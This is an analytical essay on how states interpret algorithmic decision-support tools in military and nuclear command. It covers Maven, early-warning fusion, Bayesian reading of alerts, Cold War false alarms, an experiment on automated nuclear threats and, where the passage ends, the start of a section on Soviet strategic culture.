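# How states differ in reading algorithmic decision-support tools in military and nuclear planning, and whether dialogue can narrow the differences

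## What decision-support tools do in military and nuclear planning

A decision-support tool is software that processes information for a human decision-maker. It may issue a warning, estimate a probability, summarise data, or rank or recommend options, but it does not carry out the decision. Armed forces have used such software since the Cold War. Newer tools rely on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their best-documented uses are in conventional (non-nuclear) operations, but some are used in or close to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces.

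*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition of decision-support tools under which an algorithm suggests solutions that a human expert can accept or reject. Autonomous weapons and automatic launch systems omit that human choice. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets by itself, and an automatic launch system would fire nuclear weapons when sensor readings met preset conditions. Some analysts want to delegate nuclear decisions to automated systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists.

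Whether software counts as decision support depends in practice on what the buyer connects it to. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to offer software for tracking missile and space threats. DIU's notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for one engine that produces both pictures for human operators and a fast data feed "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The same alert could go to an analyst who weighs it or to a machine that acts on it, and only the first use is decision support.

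### From sensor to head of government

When a satellite detects a sudden patch of heat over another country's territory, the cause might be a missile's exhaust, an industrial fire or a fault in the instrument. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing American warning systems detect and track possible launches with partly automated technology and leave the interpretation to human operators. Software can help by sorting the detections. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that fewer false tracks reach the operator. Agahi suggests that software could also compare the heat signature with those of known missiles and check the readings for signs of a broken sensor. The operator sees a labelled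 track on a screen and may never see the objects that the software filtered out.

Data fusion merges reports from many sensors into one picture. The main argument for automating it is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that figure and gives the fullest public description of an American fusion tool. The software company Palantir built Maven Smart System, and the version that US Central Command used for the Middle East in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models find possible targets in drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel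 who first directed the programme, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Replacing eight or nine separate systems with one map is clearly useful, but the combined map can hide disagreements that an analyst would notice when comparing two printouts, unless its designers keep them visible. The buyers are evidently aware of this risk, since DIU's notice requires confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from.

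Software can use the fused picture to estimate what the object is, where it is going and what the other side intends by it. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), contrasts predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, with predictions of intention or national resolve, where most of the relevant facts cannot be observed. A screen can show both kinds of prediction as percentages, even though there are hardly any comparable nuclear crises on which to base the second kind.

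The tool then turns estimates into options. In Maven, a user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, based on constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the attack from the same screen. Most nuclear options come from menus that planners prepare before a crisis to save time. Software could help build or compare those menus, though the Federation of American Scientists' workshop put planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses of AI.

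Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the 2026 war with Iran, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools do in seconds work that would otherwise take hours or days. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opens its 2026 study of these tools with that statement. Both claims can be true, but they are in tension, because a commander who receives a ranked list produced in seconds has to choose how much of the tool's work to redo before making the final decision.

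In the nuclear case, information passes through more stages. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, nominated in 2025 to lead US Strategic Command, described the US system in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. The North American Aerospace Defense Command warns of air and missile attack, Space Command manages the worldwide sensors, and Strategic Command assesses missile threats and runs nuclear operations. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who commands no forces, advises the President and normally passes the President's communications to the commanders. The President alone decides. By the time the patch of heat reaches the President, it has become a short assessment and a few options, and every stage has left something out. SIPRI also lists France and Russia as sole-authority states, while China may require the agreement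 of a collective body. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, worries that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) also distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of the President's authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise it.

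American doctrine divides the work into five functions. Situation monitoring, planning and decision-making cover the path just described. Force direction carries orders down to the weapons, and force management keeps weapons and crews ready. The Federation of American Scientists counts more than 250 programmes and pieces of equipment behind these functions, so the phrase "AI in NC3" can refer to anything from a spare-parts forecast to advice on whether to retaliate.

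### Four kinds of output

SIPRI sorts decision-support tools by function into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive types. Sorting them by the output the user is asked to believe works better for comparing how states read them. That output may be a warning, an estimate of intent, a summary, or a recommended course of action.

A warning is a statement that something is happening now. DIU's proposed engine would issue confidence-scored alerts and display new data within five seconds of its arrival, with two seconds as the goal. The proposal is a request to industry, so nobody can yet say how well such a system performs. One advantage of warnings is that a second sensor can often confirm or refute them within minutes.

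CSIS reports that Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Estimates of intent are the least documented of the four, because this is one former official's account and no example of such an estimate is public.

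Summaries condense many reports into a few paragraphs. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was one component of the larger Maven system, not a chatbot running the war. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon barred Anthropic and turned to other suppliers, so officers may see differently worded summaries from a different model on the same screen. The wording matters because, as SIPRI points out, phrasing and layout can steer a reader towards an escalatory conclusion even when the tool recommends nothing.

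The most visible decision-support tools recommend courses of action. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven identified the unit best placed to hit each target in the Iran campaign and generated plans covering attack routes and munitions. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that AI systems supplied thousands of solutions to the problems set in the US Air Force's DASH experiments, which test software for managing air battles. No commander reads thousands of plans, so the rule that puts a few at the top of the list determines much of the choice.

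An error early in the chain can reach that list. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. By Klare's account, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both explanations can be true, because software that ranks targets quickly can rank outdated ones too, and its speed leaves people less time to catch them.

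The United States dominates this record partly because it publishes more. Kahn and colleagues also list Ukrainian and Israeli tools. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva pool battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. The Israeli military has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues judge that most military tools of this type are still in development.

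### Why conventional tools matter to nuclear decisions

These systems matter to nuclear decisions even though none of them launches nuclear weapons and none of the examples in use is officially part of NC3. One reason is that conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, an overlap specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry either type of warhead. In a hypothetical example from SIPRI, one state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar.

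Conventional and nuclear planning share information as well as hardware. An assessment that a language model helped write for a conventional commander can end up in a briefing on nuclear options with no indication that a model was involved. Shanahan considers this a more immediate risk than a machine with launch authority, which he thinks is relatively easy to prohibit. He wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI (software that produces new text or images) has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option.

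The other link is time. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch on warning, after sensors report an attack but before it arrives. That can leave a leader only minutes to decide. Tools used in conventional war add to the pressure by speeding up the fighting. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. A nuclear-armed opponent losing radars and command posts at that rate would have to work out very quickly whether its nuclear forces were next.

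Supporters argue that faster processing should give leaders more time to think, because verifying a warning would take less time. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop shared this reasonable hope. Others replied that quick analysis encourages quick decisions, so leaders would act sooner instead of using the extra time to think. Participants also noted that leaders can gain time by other means, such as changes in doctrine, and that nobody has tested AI against those alternatives. Designers aim to give leaders more time to decide, but there is little evidence so far that AI does this.

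### What is public and what is secret

Governments classify most information about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the systems vary with each state's weapons and doctrine. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, surveys the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and concedes that some speculation is unavoidable. Rule-based programs have been part of nuclear command since the Cold War, when they helped with missile targeting, guidance and the logistics of launch orders. All five states are now considering newer techniques, probably for collecting intelligence, spotting objects in imagery and combining sensor data.

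Expert accounts of the American case appear to conflict. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop agreed in February 2025 that parts of NC3 already used AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. That September, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. The workshop participants included "classic" rule-based programs, such as those that fuse data from several command centres for early warning, while Shanahan is mainly concerned with learning systems. Definitions may not explain all of the disagreement, given Northrop Grumman's work on missile tracks. Whether any American NC3 system uses generative AI is not publicly known. The US Air Force is openly seeking AI for a more routine purpose, an interface to maintenance data on its Minuteman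 III nuclear missiles, now scattered over some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*.

Outsiders know much less about the other nuclear-armed states. The workshop's China specialists described a military moving towards "intelligent" warfare under increasingly centralised command, but stressed that little public information supports even this description. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, but it is a delivery vehicle and is not evidence of what software advises Russian leaders. Saltini's survey does not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, and Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but this pledge does not specify what software may do before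 the final order.

Each of these governments therefore has to interpret its own tools while guessing at those of its rivals. Why would two states draw different conclusions from the same alert or ranked list? Can official or private talks between them narrow the difference?

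## How one output can mean different things to two states

Suppose two governments buy the same warning software, connect it to identical sensors and receive the same alert. They may still disagree about whether an attack is under way without either making a mistake. The right conclusion depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand and how often the user thinks the tool is wrong. The right response also depends on how harmful each possible error would be. Differences in culture, doctrine and trust in machines can all affect these judgments.

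### How far an alert should change a belief

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century thinker Thomas Bayes, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 1 in 50 is the same as odds of 1 to 49. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the user's odds of an attack before the alert, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alert is during an attack than without one.

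In an invented example, a tool detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 95, meaning that an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. A state on calm terms with its neighbours puts the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. After the alert, the odds of an attack are 95 to 999, a probability of about 9 per cent. Another state, which is in the middle of a crisis or has a security establishment that has long expected a surprise attack, puts the chance at 1 in 50. The same alert raises the odds to 95 to 49, a probability of about 66 per cent.

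The figure is only 9 per cent, even though the tool catches 95 per cent of attacks, because quiet days far outnumber attacks. At the calm state's prior, 100,000 days would include 100 attacks, and the tool would catch 95 of them. It would also give false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 quiet days. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

If the tool stays the same but its users come to believe that it gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 19 and the two probabilities fall to about 2 per cent and 28 per cent. The same alert then means something different to them, even if their belief is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses the term "trust gap" for a period in which a technology works better than people think, and argues that the opposite error is common when a technology is new.

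Priors can differ widely even among people who read the same briefings. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. With the likelihood ratio of 95 from the example, a warning at the height of the crisis would have raised Bundy's estimate to 49 per cent and Kennedy's to at least 98 per cent.

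On 5 October 1960, the early-warning system of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) indicated with 99.9 per cent certainty that the United States was under nuclear attack. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) recounts that the signal was a Greenland radar's echo off the Moon. If such a figure measures how closely a signal resembles a missile raid, the user still has to combine it with a prior estimate of how likely a raid is and some idea of what else could look like one, and in 1960 nobody knew how often the rising Moon would cause a false alarm.

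Stanislav Petrov reasoned this way without numbers. In September 1983, he was on duty when a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American intercontinental missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) reports that Petrov doubted the alert because the United States seemed unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and because the system was new and had seen little testing. The small number made the alert less probable if an attack was real, and the system's newness made it more probable if there was none, so both lower the likelihood ratio. For example, if a real attack would look that small once in a hundred times, and a new system would produce such an error just as often, the ratio would be 1 and the alert should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of an attack. Petrov correctly treated the alert as a false alarm. The system had mistaken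 sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

The absence of a signal can also be evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies a Bayesian warning model to the days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Japanese fleet had gone silent on the radio, and the paper finds that this silence was highly informative but that American analysts misread it. The strength of the evidence depended on how much more probable the silence was if the fleet was sailing to attack than if it was on other business.

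Besides estimating the chance that an adversary is already preparing an attack, the analyst in their model has to judge the adversary's intentions and capabilities, which determine how a crisis will develop from any given stage. Blum and Paté-Cornell give the example of a country that has a light-water reactor and a small centrifuge plant to make fuel for it. An analyst who thinks the country wants energy independence and lacks the industry to go further may expect it to stop there. Another who thinks it fears for its territory and has the industry to reprocess plutonium will see the same reactor as a step toward a weapon. Two intelligence services could therefore agree on everything in a satellite image and still make different forecasts.

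### When acting is better than waiting

A probability does not say what to do. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, c the cost of acting on a false alarm and m the cost of ignoring a real attack. Acting is an error only if there is no attack, so the expected cost of that error is (1 − p) × c. Waiting is an error only if the attack is real, and its expected cost is p × m. Acting is therefore preferable when

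p > c / (c + m)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If a leader thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the leader thinks acting on a false alarm would be nine times as bad as ignoring a real attack, it is 90 per cent. For the invented warning tool, these two thresholds give the following decisions.

| Prior | Believed false-alarm rate | Probability after the alert | Decision at a 50% threshold | Decision at a 90% threshold |
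|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 9% | wait | wait |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | about 66% | act | wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 2% | wait | wait |
| 1 in 50 | 5% | about 28% | wait | wait |

Only one of the eight combinations leads to action, and changing any one of the prior, the state's opinion of the tool or the threshold reverses it. An outsider who sees one state act while another waits therefore cannot tell which of the three differs. In diplomacy, a state does little good by reassuring its rival about the quality of its sensors if the rival is worried about that state's threshold for acting.

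Thresholds depend heavily on nuclear doctrine and on the weapons a state expects to have left after an attack. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, criticizes a US Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy, for never comparing the risk of a surprise attack with the risk of releasing nuclear weapons wrongly. The commentary argues that a surprise attack is unlikely because the United States keeps nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Submarines that would survive an attack also raise the threshold, because a state that has them can ignore a real warning and still retaliate, which makes m smaller.

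Launching missiles is only one possible action, and each action has its own threshold. Suppose that sending bombers to dispersal airfields when no attack is coming does a twentieth as much harm as having them caught on the ground. The threshold for dispersal is then 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Even the calm state, with its estimate of 9 per cent, should therefore disperse its bombers, although a rival will see them leave.

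A state can also wait for more evidence. If an independent sensor with the same error rates also reports an attack, the calm state's probability rises from about 9 per cent to about 90. This increase depends on the sensors being independent. Two radars that feed the same software do not provide two pieces of evidence when the fault is in the software, and a fused display can make one error look like agreement among several sources.

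Blum and Paté-Cornell model an analyst who, in each period, updates the probabilities, projects the crisis forward and decides whether to alert the leader now or wait for another signal, given the lead time the response plans need. For simplicity, they assume that the analyst and the leader have the same preferences. In a real chain of command, an alert passes through several people with different thresholds, and an officer who fears blame for a missed attack may pass on an alert that the leader would rather not have received.

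How long a state can wait depends partly on geography. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) collects estimates of how long leaders would have to make an informed decision if they meant to launch on warning. In an attack with land-based intercontinental missiles, the most likely figure is about 20 minutes for the United States and 16 for Russia. In an attack with submarine-launched missiles, it is about three minutes for the United States and practically none for Russia. A leader with 20 minutes can ask for a second reading before deciding, which a leader with practically no time cannot do.

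### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Organisations can build priors and thresholds into their procedures without anyone doing the calculation. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair on how NORAD once assessed warnings. It gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two of them justified a high-confidence report of attack. Strategic intelligence meant a judgement of how likely the Soviet Union was to attack at the time, so the rule treated a prior as if it were another sensor. In a crisis that judgement would already be positive, and one false alarm from a satellite or radar could then be enough for a high-confidence report. The rule was cruder and more alarming than Bayes' rule. In the invented example, crisis tension and one good alert together give a probability of 66 per cent, which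 few people would call high confidence.

In a nuclear crisis, NORAD officers would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because they worried that sabotage or jamming might have caused it. According to a study of Russian nuclear forces that Barrett and colleagues cite, Russian doctrine allowed leaders in a crisis to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of the warning or command system. Both practices were dangerous because an operator whose radar has gone dark may not know for some time whether an enemy or a faulty component is responsible.

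It can be reasonable to count an outage as evidence of an attack. An attacker has good reason to blind the other side's sensors, so an outage is more probable during an attack than at other times. How much more probable depends on how often the equipment fails on its own. Ambiguous signals were common from 1977 to 1983, when American officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, the lowest level of consultation about a possible missile threat. Each year they held either two threat assessment conferences, the next level, or none. They are not known ever to have held a missile attack conference, the level at which the leader decides whether to respond. Barrett and colleagues estimate that a display conference took between one and six minutes to resolve, and their model counts an unresolved one as a sign of attack during a crisis. At the 1977 to 1983 rates, a 30-day alert,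 as long as the American one in 1962, would include between about four and 21 display conferences.

Newer tools add causes of failure that are harder to tell apart. If a machine-learning program starts to mislabel tracks, the reason may be a bad update, unfamiliar weather or an enemy who has tampered with its data. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise supported an existing worry about such "poisoned" data, which could paralyse decision-makers or lead them to escalate by accident. The likelihood ratio can explain both outcomes. A user who suspects tampering may stop believing the tool's alerts altogether, or may treat the tampering itself as the start of an attack.

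### Reading a rival's alert

A state also has to interpret how its rival responds to outputs that the state itself cannot see. In a second invented example, state B watches state A put its forces on alert. Before the alert, B saw a 5 per cent chance that A was planning an attack, and it believes that a planned attack would produce such an alert 90 per cent of the time. But A's commanders might also have ordered the alert needlessly because their own warning tools misled them.

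If B thinks that A's tools cause needless alerts 2 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 2, or 45, and B infers that the chance of a planned attack is about 70 per cent. If B puts needless alerts at 20 per cent, the ratio is 4.5 and the chance is about 19 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, B acts in the first case and waits in the second, although A has done the same thing in both. The difference comes entirely from B's opinion of software that it has probably never seen.

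B learns little if A tells it how error-prone A's tools are, because an A that was planning an attack would also want B's estimate at 19 per cent. An announcement that both a peaceful and an aggressive government would make has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An aggressive A could go further and stage a series of pointless alerts, so that B takes the last one for another error. B would learn more from information that a state planning an attack would find hard to fake or damaging to reveal, but the incentive to mislead limits how much of that any talks can produce.

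The lower figure understates the danger to B. B now thinks that A has most likely alerted its forces because of a mistake, but A's leaders may believe the false alarm. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they act on it, B's total risk of being attacked is about 27 per cent. B now has more reason to fear an accidental attack and less to fear a planned one, and this affects how it should respond. B might prepare its forces against a planned attack, but if A is reacting to a false alarm, visible preparations could convince A that the alarm was real, and a telephone call would be wiser.

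### The security dilemma and mirror-imaging

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure. The other responds in kind, and both can end up in more danger even though neither wanted a fight. Decision-support tools can contribute to this because one state's precautions become input to the other state's tools.

In the alert example, suppose that B, alarmed by A, puts its own forces on alert, and A has to interpret the move. A also starts with a 5 per cent prior for a planned attack and thinks that such an attack would produce an alert 90 per cent of the time. If A takes into account that its own alert would have provoked a peaceful B to do the same, perhaps 60 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 and the chance of a planned attack rises to about 7 per cent. If A ignores its own alert and assumes that a peaceful B goes on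 alert 2 per cent of the time, as on an ordinary day, it puts the chance at 70 per cent. A fusion tool that tracks enemy forces closely but has no record of its own side's movements would build that omission into every estimate.

Mirror-imaging is a state's assumption that its rival reasons as it does. States are prone to it because they know their own procedures much better than their rivals'. If B's warning tools rarely cause needless alerts, B may assume the same of A's and infer a probability of 70 per cent when a correct view of A's tools would give 19. B may also assume that A shares its threshold for acting. A government that would never act below 90 per cent can then overlook the danger its exercises create when a neighbour would act at 50.

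American policy in the Cold War assumed that Soviet leaders weighed nuclear risk as Americans did. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research organisation, describes a belief that each society's vulnerability to nuclear retaliation would give both governments an overpowering reason to avoid nuclear provocation. Official reports even called American vulnerability stabilising, on the ground that Soviet leaders needed confidence in their own deterrent. The belief may have been right about Soviet leaders, but it rested on an American calculation, and a warning officer in Moscow might have had quite different ideas about what the United States was willing to risk. Assuming that a rival is always less rational or more aggressive is no better, since that also substitutes a guess for information.

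### What shared understanding requires

Two states have a shared understanding when each knows what the other means by its terms and how it uses its tools, and each knows that the other knows. To see why the last condition matters, suppose B has learned that A's tools cause many needless alerts, but A doesn't know that B has learned this. A's forces then go on alert by mistake. B puts the chance of an attack at 19 per cent and stays calm, but A expects B to put it at 70 per cent and prepare to strike. A may then feel pressure to move before B does. B's knowledge can ease that pressure only if A learns of it.

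A shared vocabulary does not ensure a shared understanding, because one phrase can change its meaning even inside a single organisation. Under NORAD's procedures, a high-confidence assessment ordinarily required confirmation from more than one ground radar as well as the satellite that first reported a launch. In a crisis, a positive sign from one sensor system was enough. A Soviet officer with a perfect translation of "high confidence" would still have misjudged what American commanders had seen without knowing which rule was in force.

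Two governments can understand each other completely and still disagree about whether software should rank nuclear options, or how certain a leader must be before acting. In the alert example, B needs only a fairly accurate idea of how often A's tools are wrong and what A's commanders do when they are, and does not have to approve of the tools. States can also agree without understanding each other, as when they sign a statement that each interprets differently.

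Trust is a willingness to rely on the other side's intentions or word. Rivals usually have little of it, but they can still reach a shared understanding if they have other ways to learn, such as observing exercises or comparing accounts after an incident. An accurate understanding may even reduce trust, because a state that learns how its rival's system works may discover that the rival would launch earlier than it had thought. Wehsener and colleagues argue that lasting stability will require nuclear-armed states to share their understandings of the risks of new technologies, which is worth doing even though what they learn will not always reassure them.

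### An experiment on automated threats

Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs about a rival's machinery change how people read its behaviour. The evidence comes from one country and concerns automatic launch, which goes beyond decision support. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines whether a nuclear threat becomes more believable when a computer is to carry it out. The reasoning draws on the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who threatens nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. Handing the decision to a computer removes human reluctance, because the computer would follow its program whatever the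 consequences.

A loose precedent for the idea is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a semi-automatic system the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to ensure retaliation if a surprise attack killed its leadership. By most accounts, if the system's sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

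Schwartz and Horowitz set their scenario in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the NATO action. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

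The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use, if NATO crossed the line, more than 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake more than 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 per cent of the other group. A second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out the explicit statements that a computer or Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

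In the third study, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament each read both versions of the threat, in random order and with the milder wording. Automation made hardly any difference to how likely they thought a Russian nuclear strike was. *Out of the Loop* (2025), a preprint, reports average estimates of 38.5 per cent for the ordinary threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. Their estimates of the chance of an accident, 26.3 and 28.2 per cent, did not differ significantly either. Yet the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

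The MPs changed their decision but not their probability estimate, so something else must have changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a novel machine was involved and preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or they may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The first concerns confidence in the estimate and the second concerns the consequences that determine the decision threshold, but the data are insufficient to distinguish between them.

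In the preprint's first study, 35 per cent of the public thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, the average estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use rose only from 34.3 per cent to about 39 per cent. Putin's wording affected the MPs' estimate somewhat more than the machinery did.

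The participants answered a questionnaire about an imaginary war, in which they were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, the hardest part for the target would be deciding whether to believe that, since a state could gain from pretending. All the participants were British, so the experiment cannot show whether legislators in Beijing or New Delhi would interpret the same threat the same way. It does suggest that some of the advantage of automation comes from what others believe about it, which gives a state a reason to keep its rivals worried about its automated systems.

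### Do leaders reason in probabilities?

Very few leaders have ever multiplied odds in a crisis, and there is good evidence that people are bad at it. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) reviews research showing that overconfident people neglect base rates, meaning how common an event is to begin with. They also look for information that confirms what they already believe, and time pressure pushes them to judge quickly by feeling. McDermott thinks the problem is worst for leaders who rule personally and surround themselves with loyal advisers, because nobody near them will point out the error. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2022) adds that a leader acting on emotion or bias might carry out a nuclear threat even when doing so is irrational; one who wants revenge, for example, is not comparing c with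 m.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the right probabilities. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford University paper on American warning systems, concedes that the evidence behind them may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". Barrett and colleagues, for example, needed the probability that leaders would launch in response to a serious but mistaken warning during a crisis between the United States and Russia. They found no past case, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calmer periods they had one case, from 1995, when Russian leaders received signs of a possible missile attack from a submarine and did not launch. The object was a Norwegian scientific rocket. That one case gives a distribution for the probability of launch that averages one in three, but it would be a mistake to read that average as a forecast.

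Given these objections, the formulas cannot be treated as precise or as a description of how leaders think. Blum and Paté-Cornell intend their model to help analysts reason better, not to describe leaders' thinking. But the comparisons still hold, even if nobody knows the numbers. Other things being equal, a government that already expects an attack needs less evidence to believe that one is happening, an alert from a tool with a poor reputation carries less weight, and leaders who fear missing an attack more than starting a war by mistake will act sooner. Leaders and their organisations also do not ignore priors altogether, since NORAD's rule gave intelligence about the enemy as much weight as a satellite.

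Bayes' rule keeps the prior (what a state already believes) separate from the likelihood ratio (how strongly new evidence counts), so two states that agree about a tool's reliability will come closer to agreement as they see more of the same evidence. Psychological evidence indicates that people who look for confirmation do not keep the two separate. An official who expects an attack may read each quiet day as concealment and take each alert at face value, while a calmer counterpart attributes the alerts to faulty software. After a month of the same outputs, they could disagree more than they did at the start, so giving both sides the same data does not guarantee that their readings will converge.

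One remedy McDermott describes is to have people state why they might be wrong and what else could explain the events. Someone looking at an alert would ask how often the screen would look like this if nobody were attacking. Petrov asked a similar question in 1983 and answered it without figures.

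## Strategic culture and the Soviet RYAN programme

Two governments can begin with different estimates of how likely an attack is. One proposed reason is strategic culture, meaning the beliefs and habits about force, threat and the enemy that persist among a state's leaders, military officers, intelligence staff and experts on war. This explanation is easier to invoke than to test. RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme of the 1980s, is a good test case because it combined a decision-support tool with a worldwide search for signs of a nuclear first strike. The name abbreviates the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents add the word for "surprise" and call it VRYAN.

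### Where the concept came from

In the 1970s American planners wanted options for limited nuclear war. A small strike on selected targets was supposed to show resolve while leaving Soviet leaders a reason to stop. This could work only if they recognised the restraint and matched it. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a RAND Corporation report, Snyder (1977) doubted that they would. Snyder argued that history, institutions and politics had given the Soviet Union its own approach to strategy, and that American ideas of limited war conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. He used "strategic culture" to mean the ideas, emotional responses and habits that members of a national strategic community learn from one another.

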